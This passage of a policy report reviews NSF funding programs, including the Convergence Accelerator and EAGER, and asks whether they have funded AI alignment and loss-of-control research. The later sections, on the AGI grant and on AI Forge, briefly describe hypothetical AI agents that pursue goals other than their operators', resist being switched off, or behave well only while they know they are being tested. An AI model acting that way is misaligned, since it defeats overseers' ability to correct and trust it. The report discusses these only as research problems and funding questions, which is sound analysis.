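None of these had AI as its main subject. Protein design comes closest because the field relies heavily on AI models, but NSF asked for tools, data and training to help people design proteins. The call on personalized learning may also have attracted projects that used AI.

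NSF did not change the Ideas Lab rules when it revised its guide in December 2025. Cobb reports, however, that the draft of the replacement guide would affect Ideas Lab awards by letting NSF replace a project's lead researcher or end an award because the agency's priorities had changed. A five-year project like STAQ would be more exposed to these risks than a short EAGER.

Researchers who want an Ideas Lab on a neglected subject can't simply apply for one, because NSF has to choose the topic, reserve the money and spend months organizing the event. NSF now has far fewer staff to do this.

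## The Convergence Accelerator

NSF started the Convergence Accelerator in 2019 to turn existing research into things people would use. The program no longer makes new awards. Like an Ideas Lab, it funded teams working on subjects that NSF had chosen, but it gave people outside the agency a formal way to suggest subjects. NSF used "convergence" to mean bringing several disciplines and kinds of organization together on one problem.

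The Accelerator used more external review than an ordinary program. A team that completed the program went through outside review at least three times, and the reviewers considered its partners and future users as well as its science.

### From topic to product

Suppose a chemist in 2023 had a material that changed color in contact with lead and wanted to use it in a cheap test for tap water. She could apply to the Convergence Accelerator only if that year's call included a suitable topic.

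NSF started by asking the public for topics. According to NSF's *Convergence Accelerator Program Model*, a topic had to be broad, build on basic research, suit several disciplines and promise an impact on society at scale. NSF then paid for workshops where researchers, companies, nonprofits and officials developed the best suggestions further. Unlike Ideas Labs, these workshops only helped NSF choose the next year's topics, which it called tracks. For example, two workshops on water and climate led to a 2023 track on water quality and supply. The 2023 call also had a track on chemical sensors.

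NSF (2023), the call for that year's cohort, required applicants to submit a one-page letter of intent naming a team and at least one product. NSF used the letters only to plan its reviews and gave no feedback, so applicants, unlike those applying to EAGER, did not learn early whether their idea had a chance. A 15-page proposal was due six weeks later. Each team had to include at least two types of organization, such as a university and a water utility. Companies could also lead projects, through a parallel call.

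Outside reviewers applied NSF's two usual criteria. They also asked whether the project needed several disciplines, whether the partnership was strong, whether the team was likely to produce a good Phase 2 proposal, whether the project matched the track, and whether its ideas differed markedly from other work NSF supported.

A Phase 1 award provided up to $750,000 for 12 months. For nine of those months, the team followed a training curriculum with coaches and weekly sessions. Teams interviewed possible users, built rough prototypes, signed a collaboration agreement, designed logos and made videos. The chemist might have learned that families wanted a simple yes or no, while the utility needed an exact concentration. Learning this early could have kept her from spending three years on the wrong product, but every week of interviews took time away from the laboratory.

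The team then wrote a 20-page proposal for Phase 2, which went to another review panel. Two to four weeks after the deadline, it gave a ten-minute pitch to a separate panel and answered questions. Competing teams could attend. The presenter had to work regularly on the project, so a team couldn't hire a professional. Under the 2023 rules, the pitch panel included academics. In earlier rounds, all its members came from outside academia, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshops*.

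Phase 2 awards were worth up to $5 million. They lasted two years, according to slides from NSF (2022), and the 2023 call extended them to three years without raising the maximum. A team could spend at most $2 million in each of the first two years and $1 million in the third. It had to reserve at least 5% of its budget for work with other teams, mainly those in its own track. NSF reviewed each project after 12 months, with internal or external reviewers, and could end the funding if the team had missed its milestones.

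By the end, the team was supposed to have a way to continue without NSF funding. The chemist might have started a company to sell the test, or persuaded utilities to pay for it. The Phase 2 curriculum covered product development, intellectual property and finance to help teams prepare.

NSF risked relatively little on each team at first. For the 2023 cohort, it expected to make up to 48 Phase 1 awards, for $36 million, and up to six Phase 2 awards in each of the three tracks, which would have cost up to $90 million. A team that failed in Phase 1 cost at most $750,000, while one that finished Phase 2 could cost $5.75 million. Funding uncertain projects in stages is sensible, but it works only if the first stage tests the main uncertainty. Phase 1 mostly tested whether a team could find users and partners and build a convincing prototype. It was less likely to reveal that the chemist's material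 would stop working after a year under a sink.

### How many teams advanced

The table covers the five tracks that NSF describes on its page of past tracks.

| Cohort | Track | Phase 1 teams | Phase 2 teams | Share advancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Open Knowledge Networks; AI and the Future of Work | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| 2020 | AI-Driven Innovation via Data and Model Sharing | 18 | 6 | 33% |
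| 2020 | Quantum Technology | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| 2021 | Networked Blue Economy (ocean industries) | 16 | 6 | 38% |

Altogether, 25 of 88 teams (28%) advanced. The figures for the quantum and ocean tracks count only completed Phase 2 projects, so they would exclude any that ended early. For the 2019 cohort, NSF made nine awards but lists seven completed projects.

Teams competing for Phase 2 had already won Phase 1 funding. If NSF had funded one in five Phase 1 proposals, about 6% of Phase 1 applicants would have reached Phase 2.

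### The AI tracks

Three of these tracks concerned AI, mostly as a tool or a cause of workplace change rather than as something whose own behavior needed study.

AI and the Future of Work funded 22 Phase 1 teams. Many built systems to match workers with jobs or to retrain people whose jobs were disappearing. One of the two completed Phase 2 projects, SkillSync, used AI and national data on skills to help companies find suitable college courses for their employees. The other, LEARNER, trained emergency workers to use equipment that enhances their physical or mental abilities. Virginia Tech led LEARNER in Phase 1 and Texas A&M led it in Phase 2. The program allowed such a handover if the new lead had been part of the original team.

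The Open Knowledge Networks track funded large public collections of linked facts that software can search and combine. A network might connect a drug to the proteins it affects and the diseases those proteins are involved in. The University of California, San Francisco built one for biomedicine, and Northwestern University built SCALES, which makes court records easier to analyze. A University of Michigan team built tools for creating such networks more cheaply.

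The third track aimed to make data and AI models easier to share. Baru (2022) describes its 18 Phase 1 projects in *Enabling AI Innovation via Data and Model Sharing*. The six that advanced dealt with:

- small electricity grids that keep working when something fails;
- planned burns that reduce the risk of huge wildfires;
- biological threats in a large city;
- data on polymers;
- scenarios for water managers;
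- livestock diseases.

Each of the six served a particular industry or field. At least three teams with more general aims did not advance. Princeton was developing a standard format for describing models in neuroscience and machine learning, the University of Chicago was working on a system for coordinating data and models, and the University of California, San Diego wanted to improve searches for AI models and datasets.

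We would expect this from a program that asked teams to identify their users, since fire managers are easier to interview than everyone who might want to share a model. But there were only three general projects, so the result could also be chance. If NSF had drawn the six winners at random, it would have left out all three about 27% of the time.

### Track F and the censorship dispute

Track F, on trust and authenticity in communication systems, was in the same 2021 cohort as the ocean track. According to NSF, the cohort's Phase 1 proposals were due in June 2021 and its Phase 2 proposals in May 2022. Much of Track F's work concerned misinformation, and that work led to the program's most serious political trouble.

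On February 6, 2024, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published a staff report, *The weaponization of the National Science Foundation*. Its full title accuses NSF of funding automated tools to censor online speech "at scale" and trying to hide this. According to The College Fix's *NSF paid universities to develop AI censorship tools for social media*, the report named projects at the University of Michigan, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and MIT. The report argued that governments and technology companies could use such tools to shape public opinion by "restricting certain viewpoints or promoting others".

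The charge of censorship depends largely on how people would use the software. A program that finds posts repeating a false claim can help a journalist write a correction or help a social media company delete the posts. Congress could reasonably ask whether a federal agency should pay for a tool that companies might use to delete posts. But that possibility doesn't establish that anyone used the tool to suppress speech, or that NSF told a company what to remove.

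Some of the work that critics attacked is also hard to describe as censorship. NSF began paying out a $5 million award to George Washington University in September 2022. Senator Ted Cruz called the project a "therapy toolkit" for journalists facing harassment campaigns and asked how it promoted the progress of science, in written questions to NSF's director reproduced in Vote Smart's *Sen. Cruz Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Censorship*. That is a fair question about NSF's priorities, but helping journalists cope with harassment does not remove anyone's posts.

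The committee alleged a cover-up before it had complete evidence. Hours after releasing the report, the subcommittee subpoenaed NSF for its internal records, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, complained that NSF had not handed over "the highest priority documents". He could see this as further evidence of concealment, but it also means that the committee reached its conclusion without the records it considered most important.

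NSF denied censoring anyone. Three senior Democrats on the House science committee defended the researchers the next day (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting*, 2024). They called the report part of a year-long campaign to intimidate scientists and said that only their committee had jurisdiction over NSF. The jurisdiction argument concerns who should investigate the agency, not whether the accusations were true.

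The Accelerator's design probably made Track F an easier target. A psychologist with an ordinary grant can study why people believe rumors and publish a paper, but a Track F team had to build something, name the organizations that would use it and explain how it could affect the whole country. NSF's descriptions of the program repeatedly promise impact "at scale", a phrase the committee quoted in the title of its report. A promise that sounds ambitious for a water test can sound threatening for software that judges what people say online.

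In April 2025, under the Trump administration, NSF began terminating grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including grants for misinformation research. On the standard schedule, Track F's Phase 2 awards would have ended in 2024, so the terminations could have affected only projects that had received extra time. On its page of past tracks, NSF says the program has completed six tracks but describes only five. The missing one appears to be Track F.

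### Results as NSF counted them

In NSF's *Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships Impacts*, the figures for the Accelerator's first six years appear to be:

- 17 new organizations, of which 12 were startups and five were nonprofits;
- $67.5 million in follow-on funding;
- 1,950 people trained;
- 600 partners.

The first two are results in a sense, but modest ones. NSF spent about $67 million on the 2019 cohort alone, roughly as much as the whole program has attracted in follow-on funding. Measuring projects by follow-on funding also undervalues some of them. SCALES, for example, was meant to be a public resource, and it could be very useful to legal scholars without ever attracting an investor.

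The numbers of partners and trainees are much weaker evidence of the program's success, because teams had to have partners to apply and had to take part in training once they won an award. NSF could therefore have reported hundreds of partners even if every product had failed.

None of the four figures measures scientific results, though some teams may well have produced them. The University of Arizona, for example, developed sensors that use quantum entanglement, and a team led by the University of California, Santa Barbara designed plastics that break down in the ocean. An important discovery by either group would have counted toward NSF's totals only if it also led to a company, a partnership or more money.

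NSF's end-of-year survey had a similar emphasis, asking teams which partners they had, which they still needed, and how many people would be using their product directly in three years, with answers from tens to millions. Teams are likely to be optimistic about their own products, particularly when reporting to their funder. NSF could learn more by counting the users three years later. It could also compare the teams that narrowly won Phase 2 awards with those that narrowly missed them, since the two groups were probably similar when they pitched.

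### A poor fit for exploratory theory

The Accelerator accepted the risk that people might not adopt a product, but it tried to avoid scientific risk. In the 2023 call, NSF asked applicants at both stages to explain why there was a "high probability" that they would achieve their plans. Phase 2 reviewers had to judge whether useful products were likely within 36 months.

Suppose reviewers were comparing two projects. The first had an 80% chance of producing a tool worth $10 million to society, so its expected value was $8 million. The second was a theoretical project with a 2% chance of a result worth $1 billion, so its expected value was $20 million. Reviewers who followed the rules would have chosen the tool, even though the theoretical project's expected value was more than twice as high.

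Several other requirements would have caused trouble for a theorist. Someone trying to prove what a class of algorithms can't do may have no users to interview and nothing to prototype. Theorists can rarely predict when they will finish a proof, yet NSF could stop a Phase 2 project for missing its first-year milestones and allowed extensions only in exceptional circumstances. A theorist would also have spent much of Phase 1 in training sessions meant for people with something to launch.

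This was reasonable of NSF, because the program was for moving research into use. Theorists could still join larger teams, and some might have benefited from the contact with users. For example, Carnegie Mellon led a Phase 1 project on sharing network security data without exposing private information. A theorist on a project like that could learn that the organizations holding the data don't trust each other in the way a standard proof assumes, which might suggest a better problem to work on.

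The two-phase structure could also suit theory if NSF changed the test between phases. It could give ten theorists $100,000 each for a year, then ask outside experts which had found a promising approach or a sharper version of the question. The best two or three would get larger awards. This would drop the demand for a product but keep the Accelerator's main advantage, that NSF could look at many teams before committing much money.

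### Closure and successors

In April 2024, NSF planned to turn the Accelerator into a national program with ten regional branches, according to its event page. It scheduled events through fall 2027 but later put the expansion on hold. The notice for the *NSF Convergence Accelerator* was archived on June 7, 2025. By mid-2026, NSF listed the Accelerator among programs "either inactive or no longer making new awards", and nothing suggests that it had reopened by December. Some Phase 2 projects from the 2023 cohort could still be running, since three-year awards made soon after the September 2024 deadline would last until late 2027.

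Money and a change in priorities seem more likely reasons for the closure than Track F, since NSF announced the regional expansion two months after the House report. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* proposed cutting the technology directorate, which ran the program, from its fiscal 2024 level of $618 million to $350 million. The request did not mention the Convergence Accelerator and instead proposed new "Translation Accelerators" to move ideas from the laboratory to the market.

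The closest replacement is Tech Accelerators, which NSF launched in May 2026. It starts with agriculture, materials, ocean technology and scientific instruments. NSF plans to choose one organization to lead each accelerator and fund smaller teams, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF's Tech Accelerators Aim to Bridge the Valley of Death*. The goals are openly commercial and include licenses, startups, customers and private investment. NSF chose each Convergence Accelerator team after external review, but the lead organizations will do much of the selection in the new program, so their methods will matter a great deal.

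NSF Tech Labs takes over a smaller part of the Accelerator's function. NSF announced it in December 2025, launched it as X-Labs in May 2026, and plans to invest up to $1.5 billion over a decade. Like the Accelerator, it pays teams to take a technology from an early concept or prototype to the point where others will fund it. X-Labs teams work full time, whereas people on Accelerator projects mostly kept their jobs elsewhere. X-Labs teams also control their own operations, receive money as they reach milestones, and can be independent of any university.

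The idea draws on proposals for more exploratory research. In August 2025, Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed 25 independent "X-Labs," each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, AIP reported. NSF's version focuses more on commercial use. NSF expects teams to produce platforms ready for private investment, which again leaves little room for pure theory. As of early December 2026, NSF had announced five topics, including one on AI for physical systems, but had not named any winning teams on the program's page.

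## Whether these instruments have funded AI alignment and loss-of-control research

AI alignment seems well suited to EAGER and RAISE because the field is young and draws on several disciplines. Much of it also concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers often can't offer the preliminary data that reviewers want. Such data is even harder to get for research on loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

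NSF funds alignment research, but the awards that explicitly mention alignment came through programs that use ordinary external review. No known EAGER award has alignment or loss of control as its stated aim.

### The search for awards

Web searches up to early December 2026 for EAGER awards on "alignment", "human values" and "reward misspecification" found none that named alignment as its purpose. Reward misspecification means giving an AI system a goal that doesn't match what people want. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for leaving no visible dirt might learn to push the dirt under a rug.

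These searches have large gaps. They did not cover NSF's own award database, so there is no count of alignment awards. They also left out RAISE and terms such as "loss of control", "corrigibility" (an AI system's openness to correction), "deception", "interpretability" and "catastrophic risk", so they could have missed, for example, an EAGER award on detecting deception in language models. Conclusions about Ideas Labs and the Convergence Accelerator are more certain, at least at the level of topics. None of NSF's Ideas Labs since 2021 had AI as its main subject, and the Convergence Accelerator's AI tracks treated AI mostly as a tool, although individual teams may have touched on alignment.

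Even a complete search might find very few EAGER awards for alignment research. NSF's computing directorate made 59 EAGER awards in fiscal 2021. If it made that many each year for five years and 1% went to alignment, there would be about three. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that program officers dislike the subject.

Keyword searches can return irrelevant awards and miss relevant ones. A search for "AI" and "align" would return an NSF EAGER award on school teaching because its abstract includes the phrase "aligning AI literacy", which refers to existing lessons on computational thinking. A search for "control" returns awards in control engineering, the study of how to keep machines such as aircraft and robots stable. A search for "alignment" may miss a project on what to do when people give AI systems faulty instructions, because the project may never use that word.

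NSF's *Super Intelligence* page explains that the agency is updating its communications because an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence". The page now says that NSF has invested in "super intelligence research" since the early 1960s. If award abstracts adopt the term, a search for "artificial intelligence" will miss some new awards, and a search for "superintelligence" meant to find safety research will return many awards for ordinary machine learning.

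### EAGER awards on AI

The EAGER closest to AI alignment and loss-of-control research is about security. *EAGER: Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* provided $250,000 to the National Academy of Sciences from September 2025 to August 2026, with Jon Eisenberg as principal investigator. The grant was for a workshop on threats to AI systems and risks from their use. Participants would study notable successes and failures, and an issue paper would then lay out research priorities.

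Security research overlaps with loss-of-control research because stopping an AI agent from misusing passwords requires many of the same access restrictions as keeping out a hacker. But the abstract doesn't mention AI systems that pursue aims their developers never intended, so the award counts as technical work relevant to alignment rather than alignment research itself.

An EAGER was also a slightly odd way to fund a workshop, since NSF has a separate proposal type for conferences. At the time, NSF could fund conferences without external review only up to $100,000, so EAGER may have been the quickest way to pay for a $250,000 workshop.

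The 2020 EAGER "A Playground and Proposal for Growing an AGI" had a far more speculative aim. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle most of the intellectual tasks people can. In *Some Grant News*, Krishnaswamy (2020) describes joining James Pustejovsky of Brandeis University and Josh Hartshorne of Boston College on the project, which NSF's Robust Intelligence program funded. The team wanted to combine logical reasoning, learning through interaction with an environment, and neural networks, using each for the problems it handles best.

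In 2020, many computer scientists still considered AGI a distant or slightly embarrassing topic. A program officer backed the project anyway, so EAGER could fund at least one unfashionable idea about advanced AI. We don't know whether a proposal to control such a system would also have been funded, and perhaps nobody submitted one.

Other AI-related EAGERs have little to do with how AI systems behave. In 2025, NSF awarded $299,709 to *EAGER: Data Science + Artificial Intelligence National PD Week*, a week of training for high school teachers offered with several existing curriculum providers. The plan for the school-teaching project mentioned above is to develop a curriculum, try it with a group of teachers and revise it. Both could be worthwhile, but a training week is not an obvious case of untested, high-risk research. The National Science Board had a similar complaint about SGER. These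 awards are too few to show how common the problem is under EAGER.

### Alignment awards made through ordinary review

The Robust Intelligence program, which paid for the AGI project, has also funded research whose stated aim is alignment. NSF's core-program award *RI: Small: Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment* provides $599,969 to Scott Niekum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst from September 2025 to August 2028.

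Niekum's subject is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training AI systems to behave as people want. People look at two outputs and pick the better one. The system learns to give each output a score that predicts these choices, then learns to produce outputs that score well. In the most common version, the chance that someone prefers output A to output B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

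If 73% of people choose A, the system infers that A's score is one point higher.

According to the abstract, such methods usually rest on very strong assumptions about what a preference means. Suppose someone watches two short clips of a delivery robot. In the first, the robot slowly detours around a staircase. In the second, it rolls quickly toward the stairs and the clip ends. The viewer prefers the first clip because the robot in the second is about to fall. A system that treats this choice as a rating of what happened *within* the clips would wrongly learn that people like slow robots.

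Several other awards are CAREER grants, which support early-career faculty for five years and also go through external review. *CAREER: Responsiveness to Heterogeneous Preferences in AI Alignment and Deployment* gives Paul Goelz of Cornell University $598,252 from July 2026 to June 2031. Goelz studies what goes wrong when developers assume all users want the same thing. If 60% of users prefer one style of answer and 40% prefer another, a system that always gives the more popular answer will disappoint the same 40% every time. The project uses mathematics to find such failures, including cases where disagreement among users pushes an AI system toward an unbalanced position.

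Serena Booth of Brown University studies how people's mistakes in writing instructions lead to reward misspecification. Brown CS's *Serena Booth Receives An NSF CAREER Award For Inferring AI Specifications* (2026) quotes her argument that clear instructions are hard to write even for narrow tasks, because the people writing them have limited information and make common reasoning mistakes. If a researcher can model those mistakes, an AI system could infer what the person probably meant from a flawed instruction. According to NSF, the CAREER award is for $442,685 and also supports an AI policy summer school.

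NSF has awarded Yorie Nakahira of Carnegie Mellon University $500,000 for *CAREER: Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control*, which it classifies under control systems, probability and robotics. It has also funded a project in Evanston, Illinois, on keeping language models aligned with people's preferences when the training data contain errors or the preferences change. The researchers plan to test their methods in biochemistry and public health.

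| Project | Instrument | Amount | Period | Average per year | Relation to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niekum, meaning of preferences | Core program | $599,969 | 2025–2028 | $200,000 | Names it |
| Goelz, differing preferences | CAREER | $598,252 | 2026–2031 | $120,000 | Names it |
| Booth, faulty instructions | CAREER | $442,685 | Announced 2026 | – | Technical work that bears on it |
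| Nakahira, safety in control systems | CAREER | $500,000 | 2025–2030 | $100,000 | Technical work that bears on it |
| Eisenberg, AI security workshop | EAGER | $250,000 | 2025–2026 | $250,000 | Technical work that bears on it |
| Pustejovsky and Hartshorne, AGI | EAGER | – | 2020 | – | Aims to build general AI |
| Training week for teachers | EAGER | $299,709 | 2025 | – | None |

Outside reviewers are evidently willing to support some alignment research, which weakens the case that the field needs funding that bypasses them. However, the funded projects extend subjects that reviewers already know, such as preference learning, voting theory and control engineering. Judging by their titles, the projects are about how an AI system can learn what people want or act safely around them, and none is about keeping control of a system that resists correction.

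A panel would be less likely to fund a two-year project on whether any training method could make an AI agent indifferent to being switched off. Reviewers could reasonably object that the agent doesn't exist, that the definition of indifference is disputed and that the plan has no milestones. These are also good reasons to start with a small exploratory grant, so EAGER would probably add most in this part of the field, where no NSF awards have turned up.

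### The EAGER call on AI and society

NSF came close to inviting proposals on AI alignment and loss of control in November 2018. *EArly-concept Grants for Exploratory Research on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Society* (2018) asked for EAGER proposals on the social challenges of AI. Its first topic was "safety, robustness, and accountability of AI systems", and it sought principles for safe and trustworthy AI, including how people and machines should share responsibility. The other six topics covered fairness, explanation, privacy, ethics, economic effects and social consequences.

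NSF ran the call with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studies good practice in AI. They planned up to 15 awards of up to $300,000 each over two years, for a maximum of $4.5 million, which matches the size of the joint fund that the Partnership on AI announced.

The arrangement was delicate because the partnership's board chair, Eric Horvitz, ran Microsoft's research laboratories and was helping to fund research on the harms of technology. To keep the partnership at a distance from the research, NSF made all the decisions about review and awards, and the partnership had no say over how researchers used the money. Membership in the partnership did not count in an applicant's favor.

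Applicants sent a one-page prospectus to a single NSF mailbox by January 9, 2019. If program officers approved it, NSF invited the researcher to submit a full EAGER proposal to a particular program. Researchers, especially newcomers, therefore didn't have to guess which officer might be interested.

The call was less helpful to technical alignment researchers because NSF gave priority to teams that combined computing with the social, behavioral and economic sciences. A mathematician with an idea for making an AI system accept correction could apply, but would have been at a disadvantage without a social scientist. If NSF had spread the money evenly over the seven topics, safety, robustness and accountability together would have received about $640,000, or two full-sized awards. No public list of the winners seems to exist, though NSF could easily produce one because every title had to include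 "AI-DCL:".

NSF's *Fairness, Ethics, Accountability, and Transparency*, a letter from the same directorate signed by the same official, invited researchers to send proposals on those subjects to the computing directorate's core programs, where reviewers would consider them alongside all other proposals. It was not an EAGER call, and NSF said it was neither a special competition nor a new program. The letter showed applicants that NSF was interested and gave them a keyword to put in the project summary, but it did not offer an easier form of review.

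In 2019 NSF and Amazon issued a full call for proposals under a program dedicated to fairness in AI, with letters of intent due on May 10. NSF made 21 awards in the first two rounds and 13 more later, according to Amazon Science.

The fairness program more likely came from Amazon's money and existing interest in biased algorithms than from the results of EAGER grants on AI and society. NSF accepted proposals for those grants until February 28, 2019, only ten weeks before letters of intent for the fairness program were due, so none of the EAGER projects could have produced results by then.

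### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF had no safety program until four years later, when it posted *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* on February 27, 2023. It ran the program jointly with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The program used ordinary external review and had fixed deadlines for full proposals in May 2023 and January 2024.

Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the program and listed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, an area that also covers loss of control. The program's official aim was broader. NSF wanted foundational research on making systems that learn from data, including autonomous and generative AI, safe and resilient. In late 2023 NSF announced $10.9 million for the first set of projects.

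NSF put over $800 million into AI-related activities in fiscal 2023, including about 500 new projects, according to GovCIO's *NSF funded 500 new AI programs in 2023 with more to come*. The first safety awards were equal to about 1.4% of that amount, but they were worth more than twice as much as the whole call on AI and society.

Some of the projects were close to traditional engineering. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania won an award to connect "offline design" with "online adaptation" (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). Engineers can check a robot thoroughly before they release it, but it may then adjust its behavior to conditions they never checked. NSF lists another award from the partnership with Open Philanthropy, worth up to $400,000 and running to July 2027. The researchers on that project test their methods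 on small self-driving cars and in a simulator.

Whether this counts as alignment research depends on how one expects AI to fail. If the main danger is that systems behave badly in unfamiliar situations, a toy car that leaves its track on a new surface is a cheap and useful model of the problem. But an AI agent that understood it was being tested could behave well until the test ended, and experiments with toy cars, which can't recognize a test or try to hide a fault, provide little evidence about that risk. Most of this work therefore seems to fall between technical research relevant to alignment and research on ordinary reliability.

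The program's move in this direction is understandable. Researchers propose what they already know how to do, and in 2023 far more of them knew how to verify a controller than how to study deception. External reviewers also had established standards for judging verification proposals. A few EAGERs on more unusual questions would have been a sensible addition, and could have cost little compared with the rest of the program.

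Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is evidence against one argument for internal review, that outside review is too slow. NSF posted the call in February, received proposals in May and announced awards in the fall, about eight months later. A program with its own money and a fixed deadline can evidently use outside reviewers without being very slow. NSF has since archived the call, and its last deadline was in January 2024.

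The call on AI and society, the fairness program and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems all had outside money. NSF's internal routes let a program officer act without waiting for a partner, but in these cases having partners seems to have mattered more than being able to skip review. Outside money, like INSPIRE's central account, reduces how much a program has to take from its own budget.

### Calls since the AI Action Plan

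In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended a program to advance AI interpretability, control and robustness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) would lead it, with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation taking part. NSF and DARPA announced the resulting program, AI Forge, in June 2026.

AI Forge is the clearest case of NSF helping to sponsor research on loss of control. One of its purposes is to lay the groundwork for "meaningful human control" over more capable AI systems in the future. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 research challenges, and several would be familiar to alignment researchers:

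- Developers may specify the wrong goal, or an AI system may learn a goal that works in training and fails elsewhere. The program wants models that recognize when they are unsure and ask a person for guidance.
- An AI agent's goals may differ from its operator's, so the program wants secure enclosures designed on the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy.
- Capable agents may notice that they are in a test and behave differently, which makes ordinary tests poor predictors of behavior in real use.

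The list drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months.

AI Forge does not use EAGER, RAISE or an Ideas Lab, but its selection process resembles the Convergence Accelerator's, with a short written application followed by a pitch. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* says that each university can submit one abstract of up to five pages per cycle. A governing council chooses teams to present at a pitch day, then picks the winners, who get 12 months of funding. The first cycle limited each project to $1.5 million, not counting cloud computing.

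AI Forge accepts only one abstract per university, which could disadvantage unusual ideas. The package needs a signed endorsement from the university's administration, so a researcher may have to win a campus-wide competition before anyone at AI Forge sees the proposal. Administrators who want to win will probably prefer a large laboratory with a working prototype. An EAGER applicant has to persuade one program officer but doesn't have to compete within the university first.

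The eligibility rules also allow only US citizens and permanent residents to lead or co-lead a project, although others can take part with approval. However, AI Forge wants teams to release their results under permissive open-source licenses, so civilian researchers should benefit from work that the program chose for its military value.

*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends the DARPA program to alignment researchers as a way to get their work into government and military systems. It reproduces a letter from the program manager, Matthew Marge, that mentions projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. Universities were interested, and DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. But the program had no active projects in late August 2026, and the page listed no awards in October.

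NSF's recent calls on AI mostly concern topics other than alignment and loss of control. NSF issued two Dear Colleague Letters and a full call on AI in education to carry out an executive order on teaching young people about AI. *Unleashing a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery through the Genesis Mission* seeks research that uses AI to speed up science. In February 2026, an NSF letter used an existing program for open-source software to invite work on protocols that let AI agents from different organizations exchange data and carry out tasks together. In a message to researchers about the Action Plan, the head office of NSF's computing directorate highlighted a $100 million investment in five AI research institutes and a hub that coordinates them.

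NSF has also issued EAGER calls on AI education and infrastructure. A 2024 call invited proposals under the label "EducateAI". Another concerned the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. Neither was about alignment, and no EAGER call on alignment appears to have followed the Action Plan.

### What award records leave out

NSF's records leave out failed concept outlines, so they don't show whether program officers rejected a subject or nobody proposed it. If program officers turned alignment ideas away, NSF could recruit officers who know the field or ask experts to read a sample of rejected outlines. If few researchers applied, clearly and publicly inviting alignment proposals would help more. For the call on AI and society, every prospectus went to the same mailbox, so NSF could fairly easily count how many were about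 safety and how many of those received an invitation.

Abstracts also don't fully show why researchers do their work. A researcher worried about losing control of advanced AI may write only about robustness if the program's name includes that word, while another may add "alignment" to a conventional project because the term has become fashionable. Someone reading only the abstracts could misclassify either project. NSF would get a more reliable answer by asking a few specialists to read the full proposals, much as Abt Associates asked experts to rate summaries of INSPIRE projects.

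### Whether small awards suit a young field

An EAGER seems large enough for early theoretical work. After overhead, a maximum award leaves about $258,000, which could pay a postdoctoral researcher for two years and cover part of a professor's summer salary. That might be enough to find out whether a definition of corrigibility is coherent, or whether a proposed method has an obvious flaw. Before overhead, a maximum EAGER provides $200,000 a year, the same as Niekum's grant and more than Goelz's or Nakahira's.

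A team that wants to train large models or run thousands of AI agents could spend an entire EAGER on computing. It may also need access to models that companies don't release. AI Forge plans to offer university teams both computing power and access to leading models, which a program officer can't arrange through an EAGER. Small awards might therefore steer alignment research toward theory and toward experiments on small or older models, and only some of that work would carry over to stronger systems.

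The time limit on EAGER awards is probably a bigger weakness than their size. A doctoral student typically needs about five years, so a professor can't responsibly build a research group on two-year awards. CAREER grants last long enough. A young professor's department can also take a CAREER grant as evidence that outside experts consider the subject respectable. An EAGER is weaker evidence because it may have had no outside reviewers. A field that needs professors, students and eventually its own reviewers would benefit more from a steady program than from occasional exploratory grants.

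Short awards have advantages in a field that changes as quickly as AI. If a researcher finds a new kind of failure in a current model, the model may be obsolete after six months of ordinary review. An EAGER project could start sooner and finish while the question still matters.

Dependence on one program officer can also both help and hurt a field. The AGI project may have been funded because one officer was sympathetic. But many officers are rotators, who work at NSF temporarily, so a field that depends on them could lose its support when they leave, without anyone at NSF deciding to drop it.

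A themed call would deal with much of this. NSF could repeat the 2018 arrangement for research on alignment and loss of control, with several program officers reading the outlines and no preference for teams with social scientists. Fifteen awards at the current maximum would cost $6 million, less than 1% of the more than $700 million that NSF says it invests in AI each year. NSF could also publish the number of outlines it received, to show how much demand there is.

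British experience suggests that researchers would respond to a call that explicitly asked for alignment proposals. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund open to researchers around the world for work on keeping AI systems in line with human intent and under human control. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the fund's first 60 awards and new partners who brought total funding to £27 million.

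## What the evaluations can and cannot show

No published study seems to have split similar proposals between NSF staff and outside experts for selection and then followed the results. The existing evaluations examine different instruments and address different questions.

| Instrument | Who decides | What they judge | Speed | Money per project | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant | Program officer, after at least one outside review | Full proposal | 6.5 months on average in fiscal 2025 | Varies | Studies at other agencies of whether scores predict results |
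| SGER | Program officer | Two to five pages | No published average | $57,000 on average | Survey of grant holders, with no comparison group |
| EAGER | Program officer | Outline, then eight pages | No published average | Up to $400,000 | No public evaluation |
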